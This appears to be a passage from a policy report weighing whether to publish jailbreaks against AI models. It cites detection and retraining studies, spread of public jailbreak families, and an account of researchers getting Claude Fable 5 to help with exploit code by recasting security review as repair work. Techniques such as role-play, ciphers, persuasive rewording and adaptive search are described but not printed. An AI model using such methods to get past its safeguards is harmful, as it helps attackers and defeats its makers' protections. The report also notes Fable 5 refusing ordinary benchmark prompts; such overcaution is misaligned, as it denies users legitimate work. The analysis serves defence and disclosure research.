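Rescorla's argument for silence about software flaws depended on how likely someone else was to find the same flaw. For jailbreaks, this is often the wrong thing to estimate, because an attacker can use any other jailbreak that works equally well.

Timm and colleagues estimated that a random search with their tools would find a universal jailbreak for an average of about $58 on one of the two weaker models and $278 on the other. Those figures assume that the attacker already has similar tools, which took experts some effort to assemble. Even so, when a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, keeping one secret or blocking only that one hardly makes the model safer. Publishing a single prompt therefore does little to harden or weaken the model unless its maker uses the prompt to block the whole technique.

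Disclosure matters more when a model is well protected. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold between makers. For a well-protected model, the Goldilocks zone is wide because many people could paste in a finished prompt but could not or would not do the work that Anthropic's public challenge demanded. The maker also learns more from a jailbreak report, because it knows of fewer remaining weaknesses. Both effects are reasons to tell the maker promptly, and the effect on attackers is also a reason not to publish the prompt before the fix.

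Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same test to defenders, who gain nothing from a publication if they already know what it contains. They expected large technology companies to be the most likely to make such discoveries independently. That now seems even more likely, since OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that this attacker finds more successful attacks than human testers do. Smaller makers without such systems have more to learn from publication but may have fewer staff to act on it.

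### Unknown flaws or routine testing tools

In November 2025 two security writers disagreed about which kind of software disclosure is most like publishing an attack prompt. They were discussing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user or operator. Their arguments mostly apply to jailbreaks too, because both attacks are text and fixes for both are often incomplete.

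*AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, by Disesdi Susanna Cox, criticizes security firms that put libraries of successful prompts on the open internet. Cox argues that no patch exists for these attacks. On this view, publishing the prompts helps attackers but not defenders. Even if a defender trains a system to resist 50,000 prompts, an almost endless number of variations remain, and an attacker can keep changing a published prompt until a version gets through.

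Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied that people had made the same argument against Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made software exploits. Defenders benefit from understanding how attacks work, Miessler wrote, and a defense that stops 50% to 90% of them is still worth having. Capable attackers already know how to generate and combine prompts automatically. Miessler also said professional testers don't publish the exact prompts that worked against their clients.

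Miessler summarized the opposing case as a claim that these prompts are like zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not know about or has not had time to patch. Security researchers generally agree that nobody should publish those immediately. But the comparison does not quite fit Cox's own argument. Once a patch exists, a software flaw is no longer a zero-day, and publishing it becomes much easier to defend. If attack prompts can never be patched, the argument supports keeping them secret permanently.

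Neither writer offers much evidence on the points that would settle the matter. Miessler's 50% to 90% is illustrative, not measured. Miessler supports the claim that attack tools help defenders on balance with a debate among AI agents, which had mixed results. Cox's claim that defenders gain nothing is hard to reconcile with model makers blocking whole families of public techniques. Miessler's claim that attackers already know the methods is true of skilled attackers, but the Goldilocks argument is about less skilled ones.

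A jailbreak prompt resembles a zero-day if it still works against a well-protected hosted model and the model's maker has not seen it. If the major makers already block the prompt, it resembles a Metasploit module, useful mainly for checking whether other systems block it too. The same prompt can be both if one maker has blocked it and another has not.

### Software and AI models compared

The last column uses ordinary software as the baseline, so "stronger" means the case for publishing a jailbreak is stronger than it would be for a comparable software flaw.

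| Feature | Software | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Effect on the case for publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Often a block on the prompt and close variants; the underlying weakness may remain | Only in later versions | Weaker for both, especially open-weight models |
| Who installs it? | Users, often slowly | The maker, for everyone at once | Whoever runs each copy, if they choose to | Stronger for hosted models, weaker for open-weight models |
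| Can attackers study the fix? | Yes, by examining the patch | Only by testing prompts from outside | Yes, if the maker releases a new version | Stronger for hosted models |
| Does one flaw affect many makers? | Sometimes, through shared code | Often, depending on each maker's safeguards | Often, and it may also affect hosted models | Weaker until all affected makers have had time to respond |
| Would attackers manage without it? | Often, though estimates differ | Easily if safeguards are weak, with much more work if they are strong | Usually, by removing the safeguards | Weaker for well-protected hosted models; publication adds little risk for open-weight models |
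| How much skill does it take to use? | Little with working code, more with only a description | Little with a finished prompt | Little with a finished prompt | Weaker for finished prompts than for general descriptions |

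## How fast a published jailbreak is blocked and how fast it is used

The break-even rule compares how much publication speeds up repair with how much it increases attacks. Researchers have estimated both for software flaws but have only partial measurements for jailbreaks. They know something about how quickly detectors go out of date and how few examples a defender needs, but much less about when attackers start using a published prompt. The best-documented repair of a commercial model, Anthropic's June 2026 update to Claude Fable 5, followed a private report.

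### How quickly a detector goes out of date

AI companies' records of real requests would be the ideal data for this question, but outside researchers generally cannot use them for privacy reasons. Piet and colleagues instead used their corpus of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

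The researchers also retrained the detector every week. Labeling each week's requests by hand would be expensive, so they had the current detector sort them into jailbreaks and harmless requests, then trained the next version as if those labels were correct. Over the whole period, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Both figures are for a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests. Retraining on human labels gave the same result.

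The method needs enough human-labeled data at the start, because a detector that labels its own training data can also train on its own mistakes. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month and allowed a 1% false positive rate, the retrained detector did slightly worse than one they never updated.

Retraining also depends on jailbreaks changing slowly. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, and they cover only universal, human-written, single-message jailbreaks. They also tested two kinds of automated attack that other researchers had already published but that were missing from the training data. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. A detector can therefore keep up with the prompts on forums and still miss attacks that a reader of the research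 literature could generate.

A second system from the same study did better on those attacks, catching 51% and 79%. It tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When a request draws a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers those too. Because the system starts from a harmful answer, it can alert engineers to a new jailbreak but cannot prevent its first use.

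The data set has two weaknesses as evidence about publication. First, 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day from just 76 JailbreakChat prompts, favoring those with many or fast-rising votes, and attached a different harmful question each time. The same prompt could therefore appear in both training and testing, and a repeated prompt is easier to detect than a new one. Second, they dated each JailbreakChat prompt from the day its votes peaked and discarded the earlier data. This excludes the period between a prompt's first appearance and its peak popularity, when a quick fix would prevent the most harm.

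### Blocking a technique from a few examples

Weekly retraining relies on new jailbreaks appearing in ordinary traffic. A maker that has just received a report of one could act sooner if it can learn to block the technique from very few examples.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defender could block six kinds of attack on three models after seeing one successful example of each kind. The researchers trained a classifier to screen inputs, using 1,000 imitations of each example that a language model wrote for other harmful requests. The success rate of the six attacks fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen fell by a factor of more than 15. A 15-fold reduction would take an attack that worked 30% of the time down to 2%.

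Most of the benefit came from the imitations. A classifier trained only on the original examples let through 12% of attacks on average, and adding all the imitations cut that to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues also tried filters that match fixed text patterns, which worked well against the original attacks but lost more of their effect against the altered ones.

This weakens the argument that publication speeds up repair, since a private report can supply the example. If the maker acts on the report immediately, any increase in attacks from publication is a net loss under the break-even rule. Publication can still speed up repair if the maker ignores private reports, or if other companies need the example and would not otherwise get it.

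Results may be worse in practice. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might find ways around it. The increase in false positives was small, but it would probably be larger on other requests, because the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on fast repair when a single answer can cause serious harm.

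Even a widely published technique can get past a classifier that nobody updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on three kinds of jailbreak from the research literature. Llama Guard detected 50% of the attacks of the first kind, 20% of the second and 12% of the third.

The most realistic test so far comes from a classifier that Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells to screen requests to its customers' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now uses AI agents to update the classifier. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply a description and at least 30 examples, the agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the classifier and test whether it is ready to release.

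An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did it all. Between April and June 2026, the agents handled 14 of the 15 new threats the company faced. They failed on the other, an attack in a language for which they could not write good training data.

These figures are Sangfor's own, and they measure time only from when staff begin to confirm a suspected threat. They exclude the time taken to notice a new jailbreak and the review before release. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail were new harmful subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. For the other three, they tested the classifier on attacks rebuilt from academic papers and not used in its training. Its score, which penalizes both missed attacks and wrongly blocked harmless requests, rose from 71–82 out of 100 to 92–97.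 The classifier had apparently learned something about each technique beyond the wording of its training examples.

Sangfor's staff look for new techniques in research preprints, security forums, customer feedback and their own tests. This is direct evidence that publication helps some defenders. Publication probably matters most to companies like Sangfor that screen other companies' models, because someone who reports a jailbreak privately to OpenAI or Anthropic has no obvious reason to tell the screening companies too.

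Fast updates don't have to increase false positives. Sangfor's original classifier blocked about 67% of harmless role-play requests in one test, apparently because many jailbreaks also use role-play. An updated version blocked less than 2% of them and still caught nearly 98% of the harmful ones. The agents had included harmless role-play requests in the training data so that the classifier would learn that role-play alone is not a sign of harm.

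Makers can also generate attacks instead of waiting for reports. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continuously against an automated attacker. It caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, more than any classifier its developers compared it with. However, benchmarks are fixed collections, so this result doesn't measure how quickly the system would block a newly published technique.

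Some plans for safe deployment depend on repairing safeguards very quickly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a maker might argue that its safeguards are adequate, assumes a repair every 24 hours. At that pace, an attacker who found a universal jailbreak might get only a few answers before it stopped working. Sangfor meets that schedule only if the time spent noticing the threat and reviewing the update is excluded. Anthropic estimated that simple classifier adjustments would take 1 to 10 days.

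### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

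Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have broken the model, but the claim is disputed. CyberScoop reported that since the model's release, outside researchers had not found ways past its safeguards around hacking, and Anthropic said that every jailbreak disclosed to it had produced harmless answers or minor findings.

The government acted on a different, private finding. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had written a report on a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model.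 Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

The government's reasoning is the least documented part of this case. Anthropic says that the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the jailbreak allowed Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how a flaw can be exploited. Security teams use such code to understand and fix flaws, but it can also give attackers a starting point.

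Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first program to pay people for reporting flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on Luta Security's website, she explained that the researchers had given the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the repairs.

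Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. She argued that defenders do this work every day and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at fixing software. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts had called on the government to withdraw the order.

Anthropic's own description of the jailbreak changed somewhat. On June 12 it described a "potential" narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. It objected that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, new releases would halt across the industry. By June 30 Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past its safeguards, but it still considered the finding minor. It said it had asked eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the one exploit demonstration in the report, and all of them could. If so, the jailbreak gave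 attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behavior. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it did not give a figure for variants. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeated Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

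Anthropic did not publish how much false positives increased on routine coding and debugging either. It says that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users may still get an answer. Fable 5 was already blocking a lot of harmless work before the change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, it passed every prompt to Opus 4.8.

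Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small gap in the safeguards exposes only low-risk behavior. It calls this a safety margin and says that Amazon's technique did not get past it. In a later Luta Security post, Moussouris argued that models limited in this way are more dangerous than models without guardrails, and that attackers could use open-weight or foreign models instead. The increase in false positives on coding work is consistent with Moussouris's earlier prediction that a fix would hurt defenders, but without a figure for the increase, it is hard to tell how much it hurt them.

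The episode shows that a well-staffed maker under extreme pressure can block a reported technique in less than three weeks. It does not show that publication would have the same effect, because Amazon's report was private and the pressure came from a government order. It also doesn't show how fast attackers would have used the technique, because the model was already offline when Moussouris publicly described the general approach on June 15, and it stayed offline until the new classifier was ready. Someone who publishes a jailbreak for a model in use cannot assume that the model will be taken offline before attackers try it.

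Private reports without such pressure can fail completely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but the only reply was automated. Publishing the jailbreak might have forced the company to respond, but it would also have made the same guidance available to anyone who tried the prompt. In the Fable 5 case, the government applied the pressure, so Amazon did not have to publish anything.

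### How public jailbreaks spread

The most detailed record of how jailbreaks spread is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public data sets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. It identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. Nearly 79% of these accounts shared a jailbreak only once, while the users of 28 accounts worked on theirs for more than 100 days.

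Shen and colleagues grouped similar jailbreak prompts into 131 families. About nine in ten were small, and on average a small family involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts and seven sources, and lasted 208 days. They suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest. The harm from publishing a jailbreak may therefore depend heavily on how well it works, since a weak one is likely to disappear even if no one blocks it.

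Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. A company that watched the forums and updated its classifier within days could have blocked a prompt before it reached a wider audience. But this delay may not have lasted, because from September 2023 the websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, and some jailbreak families started there.

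One family of jailbreak prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, so they evidently thought publicity would get the prompts blocked. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can hurt attackers, because it comes from the attackers' own behavior. Their secrecy also means that public collections leave out some of the jailbreaks people were using.

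The users may have overestimated how fast jailbreaks would be blocked. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the 11 largest families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. One prompt that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for over 240 days. These figures don't show how long each prompt took to be blocked, because some prompts appeared after the earlier versions. Still, many had been circulating since early 2023, and the June version was hardly more resistant than the March one.

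The November version seems to have reacted to the jailbreaks rather than to the harm in the requests. It answered 41.6% of the test questions when Shen and colleagues asked them plainly, so adding a jailbreak now made an answer less likely. It also refused to add one and one when asked inside an old jailbreak. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The safeguard was easy to get around, since light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

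Separate safeguards helped little at the time. Shen and colleagues tested three that were available to developers, including OpenAI's moderation tool. The best lowered the average success rate of the public prompts by about nine percentage points, and the other two by three points or less. Today's classifiers are much stronger, so the months of delay in 2023 are probably a poor guide to how long a prompt would last against the best-protected models now. Those delays may be a better guide for products whose makers don't update their safeguards.

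### What is known about attackers' use

There is much less evidence about people using jailbreaks than about people sharing them. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 requests, or roughly 0.3%, while collecting harmless requests from WildChat, a public record of conversations with a chatbot. They checked by hand only the requests that drew an answer flagged as harmful, so they probably missed others. The count also doesn't show whether people had found the prompts online or how recently.

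Reports of serious misuse also lack the details needed to estimate how much publication adds to the number of attacks. Boko Haram's training in jailbreaking, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention, was reportedly meant to help members troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. A published jailbreak could therefore do very great harm, but estimating the effect of publication would require knowing which techniques the group used and when those techniques became public.

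Published techniques can stay useful for a long time, even after makers have blocked the best-known prompts. In the FAR.AI test of four makers' flagship models, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models. Blocking a published prompt therefore doesn't necessarily stop attackers, because they can still combine the technique with others. AI agents could make this easier by starting from published methods and searching for stronger ones.

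Software researchers have observed attacks far more directly. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarizes a study that used security data from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to about 100,000. In another study of 3,164 flaws, exploit code took a median of 2 days to appear but a mean of 91, because a minority took very long. The times behind the 23-day average for jailbreaks reaching websites could vary in a similar way, with some prompts arriving almost at once.

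No comparable study of jailbreaks has been found so far. Such a study would have to count daily attempts to use particular jailbreaks before and after publication, and record when the maker blocked each one. It would also need a group of similar jailbreaks that their finders reported only in private, to separate the effect of publication from the effect of reporting to the maker. Outside researchers cannot do this without the makers' records. Anthropic has at least some of these records because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

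## Whether later models resist the jailbreaks published against earlier ones

Blocking a published jailbreak with a classifier protects the model already in use. Publication would have a more lasting benefit if makers trained their next models on published jailbreaks and those models then resisted other attacks too. Counting how many of last year's jailbreaks fail on this year's model is not enough to show this benefit, because they can also fail if the maker improved its safety training in general, added a filter or simply retrained the model.

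Crediting publication with making a later model more resistant requires evidence that the maker trained on the published material, that this training increased the model's resistance, and that the resistance extends beyond the exact prompts published. Experiments on small models provide some evidence for all three. The evidence for commercial models is much weaker because it mostly compares models that differ in many ways.

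### How a published prompt enters post-training

Some developers add public jailbreaks to their safety training. The training data for Tülu 3, an open set of post-training methods and data, includes jailbreaks collected from real users. When Chang and colleagues trained their 150 small models on this data, they found that it also contained some of the public test prompts they had planned to use, so they had to drop those prompts.

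Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, measured the effects of such training. They paired 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with jailbroken versions that hid each request in a role-play or fictional scenario. Most of these versions came from data that Peng and colleagues released with their study of rapid response. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to the jailbroken version as it does to the plain request, usually with a refusal.

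There are two ways to do this. The older method records the model's refusal of the plain request and trains the model to repeat it when it sees the jailbreak. In the newer method, the model answers the jailbreak in its own words, and a frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain request, scores the answer. For each word or part of a word *y*, the score is

log *P*(*y* | jailbreak) − log *P*(*y* | plain request),

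where the first probability comes from the model in training, the second comes from the frozen copy, and both take into account the answer so far. Training pushes these differences down. Suppose the model gives a compliant opening word a probability of 60% after the jailbreak, while the frozen copy gives it 1%. The difference is about 4.1, so training makes that word less likely. If the model gives the first word of a refusal 20% and the copy gives it 80%, the difference is about −1.4, and training makes the refusal more likely.

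Han and colleagues tested three open-weight models on requests that were not in the training set. Before training, fixed jailbreaks of the same style succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. After training with either an older or a newer method, they succeeded at most 4% of the time. The researchers then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and let it revise its prompts after each reply, with up to 40 attempts per request. This attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests against the untrained models. Against Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three, it succeeded on 16.9% of requests after training with the older method and 0% after training with the newer one. Both methods had received a perfect score on that model in a test with fixed prompts.

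The older method also cut gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%, so that model's perfect resistance to both kinds of attack is worth little. The newer method kept gpt-oss-20b's accuracy at 88.4% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 80.8% to 59.2%. The paper's title calls the degradation "minimal", which does not describe this drop well.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that training on public jailbreaks can harden a model against requests that were not in the training set. But the training prompts, the fixed test prompts and the examples given to the adaptive attacker all used one style of attack, role-play or scenario jailbreaks. The result does not show whether the same training would protect against ciphers or rare languages, or whether companies get similar results with much larger models.

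### Thirteen published attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues ran 13 published attacks on ten models, using 200 requests from HarmBench. Most of the attacks generate new prompts for each request, and several revise them using the target's replies, so this is a harder test than replaying old prompts. The average success rates were as follows.

| Model | Released | Group in the study | Open-weight? | Average attack success rate |
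|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | Older | No | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | Older | Yes | 61.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | Older | Yes | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | Older | Yes | 56.6% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | Newer | No | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 2024 | Newer | Yes | 61.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Newer | No | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Newer | No | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Newer | No | 35.1% |
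| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Newer | Yes | 61.8% |

Xu and colleagues see a "qualitative leap" in the best recent models. They suggest it came from training models to reason about safety before they answer, from more extensive testing by outside attackers, and from several layers of defense.

The grouping mixes a model's age with its size and developer. Both groups include models from 2024. The older open-weight models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the newer ones have hundreds of billions. The improvement is also limited to closed models, which people can use only through the maker's servers. The four newer closed models average about 25%, against 59% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two newer open-weight models average about 62%, worse than the 53% average for the three older ones.

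That pattern could mean that the makers of closed models did more safety training, or that their servers filtered some of the attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every published attack it tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. An old jailbreak may therefore fail on a hosted model that never learned to refuse it.

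One attack from 2024, which tunes its prompt automatically, shows how misleading a comparison of two models could be. It succeeded 91% to 97% of the time on the older models and 0% to 5% of the time on the four newer closed models, but it still reached 99% on DeepSeek-v3 and 95% on Qwen3-235B. Attacks of this type work best when they can read the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. A closed model may not reveal these, so limited access may explain part of the drop. The attack never succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, but even if Alibaba had repaired that model, the repair evidently did not carry over to its later Qwen3-235B.

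Other published attacks remained about as effective. One from 2023, which presents the harmful request as part of an ordinary task, succeeded 66% to 91% of the time on the older models. It still succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two models with the lowest average attack success rates. Its code was public, so the models' developers could have trained against it. An attack that writes requests in cipher worked better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (42.5%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (9.5%), perhaps because the newer model was better at reading ciphers.

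### Whether the models had already seen the test

HarmBench came out in early 2024, so later models may have trained on its requests. A model could learn to refuse those 200 requests in any form without becoming more resistant to the attacks. Xu and colleagues checked for this kind of contamination in two ways and concluded that it was not the main cause of the improvement, but their data support that conclusion less strongly than the paper suggests.

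The researchers reran the attacks with new requests that had little overlap with HarmBench. They report that the newer models' advantage shrank only slightly, from 40.2 to 36.0 percentage points. Those figures compare two of the weaker older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with the two most resistant newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all nine models tested on both sets of requests, the average advantage shrank from about 15 points to about 6.

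Qwen2.5-Max accounts for part of that change. The automatically tuned attack never succeeded on it with HarmBench requests but succeeded 74% of the time with the new ones. The attack that hides a request in an ordinary task went from 0% to 66%. Whatever had stopped these attacks was specific to the HarmBench requests or to how the first test was run, not a general defense against the techniques. The new requests gave more reassuring results on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the automatically tuned attack succeeded 0% and 8% of the time.

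In the other check, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench to see whether exposure alone could make older models perform like newer ones. The average attack success rate on HarmBench fell by 27.9 points, to 32.1%, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Exposure therefore closed about 70% of the original gap. This makes exposure hard to dismiss, but it does not prove that exposure explains 70% of the newer models' advantage, because fine-tuning on a test probably has a much stronger effect than including it in scraped training text. Qwen2.5-7B may also have been exposed to HarmBench already. Xu and colleagues treat it as older than HarmBench, but Alibaba released it in September 2024, several months after HarmBench appeared.

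The paper also reports that the fine-tuned models improved by 26.1 points on the new requests, which would mean that most of the benefit carried over. That number is doubtful because the results listed for the fine-tuned Qwen model on new requests are identical, for all 13 attacks, to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench. Someone probably copied the wrong column. The Mistral model improved by about 35 points on HarmBench but only about 18 on new requests, so about half of the apparent hardening was specific to the requests in the training set.

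Smaller differences in the paper also call for caution, because its tables are sometimes inconsistent. One table lists a 15% success rate for a persuasion attack against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench, and another lists 32%.

This experiment is more about publishing harmful requests than publishing jailbreaks. But the two often appear together, because a typical jailbreak corpus contains complete prompts, each with a request inside it. A later model may refuse a published prompt because it recognizes the request, yet still comply when an attacker puts a different request into the same jailbreak.

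### Results for models from 2026

All ten of those models are now old. More recent tests show that the best-protected models resist many published techniques, but they don't show that each model is more resistant than the last.

Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models in July 2026, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When experts chose which public techniques to combine, they found 231 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 in Grok 4.5.

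*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares three successive Claude models using only attack methods that were already public. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed.

| Kind of published attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
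| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search that revises prompts after each reply | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 resisted every kind of attack better than Opus 4.8 did, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worse than Fable 5 on both kinds that Franco tried on it. The persuasion method dates from 2024, so Anthropic had plenty of time to learn about it, yet the method's success rate rose eighteenfold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

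Some of that rise may come from the test, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and it may have written more persuasive prompts. The earlier improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 under adaptive search may come largely from a separate safeguard that blocked requests, not from anything the model had learned about jailbreaks. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

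The two studies can both be right about Fable 5. Franco counted individual harmful answers on a wide range of subjects, including misinformation and fraud. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks and looked for jailbreaks that worked reliably on weapons and cyberattacks, where makers concentrate their safeguards.

### What retraining changes by chance

Chance can also make an old jailbreak fail on a new model. In the small models that Chang and colleagues trained, a new pretraining run usually changed which attack worked best, even though nobody had fixed anything between runs.

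Individual prompts also didn't carry over reliably from one model to another. Chang and colleagues looked at prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times out of ten. A model with the same pretraining but a new post-training run also failed that often on 75% of those prompts, and a separately pretrained model did so on 61%. Someone who tried one of these prompts on the separately pretrained model would therefore find it less effective about four times in ten, and might wrongly conclude that the developer had trained against it.

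The researchers repeated one pretraining run with the same random starting point and the same order of data. The resulting models still differed from the original in which prompts they refused, and the differences were nearly as large as for models from unrelated runs. The starting point was therefore not the main cause. Tiny variations in how chips carry out the calculations seem to be enough to change the outcome of training, so a company could not exactly reproduce its old model's weak spots.

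Chance probably can't explain every difference between models, though. The prompts that worked best on one model still worked nearly as often, on average, after a new pretraining run. Average success rates also varied much less than the ranking of attacks. A model's average was typically 3.4 percentage points from the average for all models with the same pretraining data, so two such models would typically differ by about 5 points. If larger models behave similarly, chance could explain why a famous prompt stops working or why two releases differ by a few points, but it could not plausibly explain the 42-point difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini.

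The larger differences could still have many other causes. In the models that Chang and colleagues trained, the choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in average vulnerability. Commercial models from different years differ in their pretraining data as well as in their safety training, size and filters. A large improvement is therefore more than luck, but we can't conclude that published jailbreaks caused it.

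### Why fixed prompts overstate hardening

Testing a model with a fixed jailbreak measures its resistance to a prompt that its maker may have had for months. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, fixed jailbreaks succeeded on about a third of requests to models that had not been trained to resist them, while an adaptive attacker that revised its prompts succeeded on nearly all of them. Some of the public jailbreaks the researchers had collected for training also failed on these models, so they had to generate replacements. A tester who used only the old prompts would have thought the models fairly resistant.

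Franco found a similar difference in commercial models. Fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 in about 47,000 attempts on each, so testing only those disguises would have made both models look practically immune. But adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively, mostly within the first one or two revisions.

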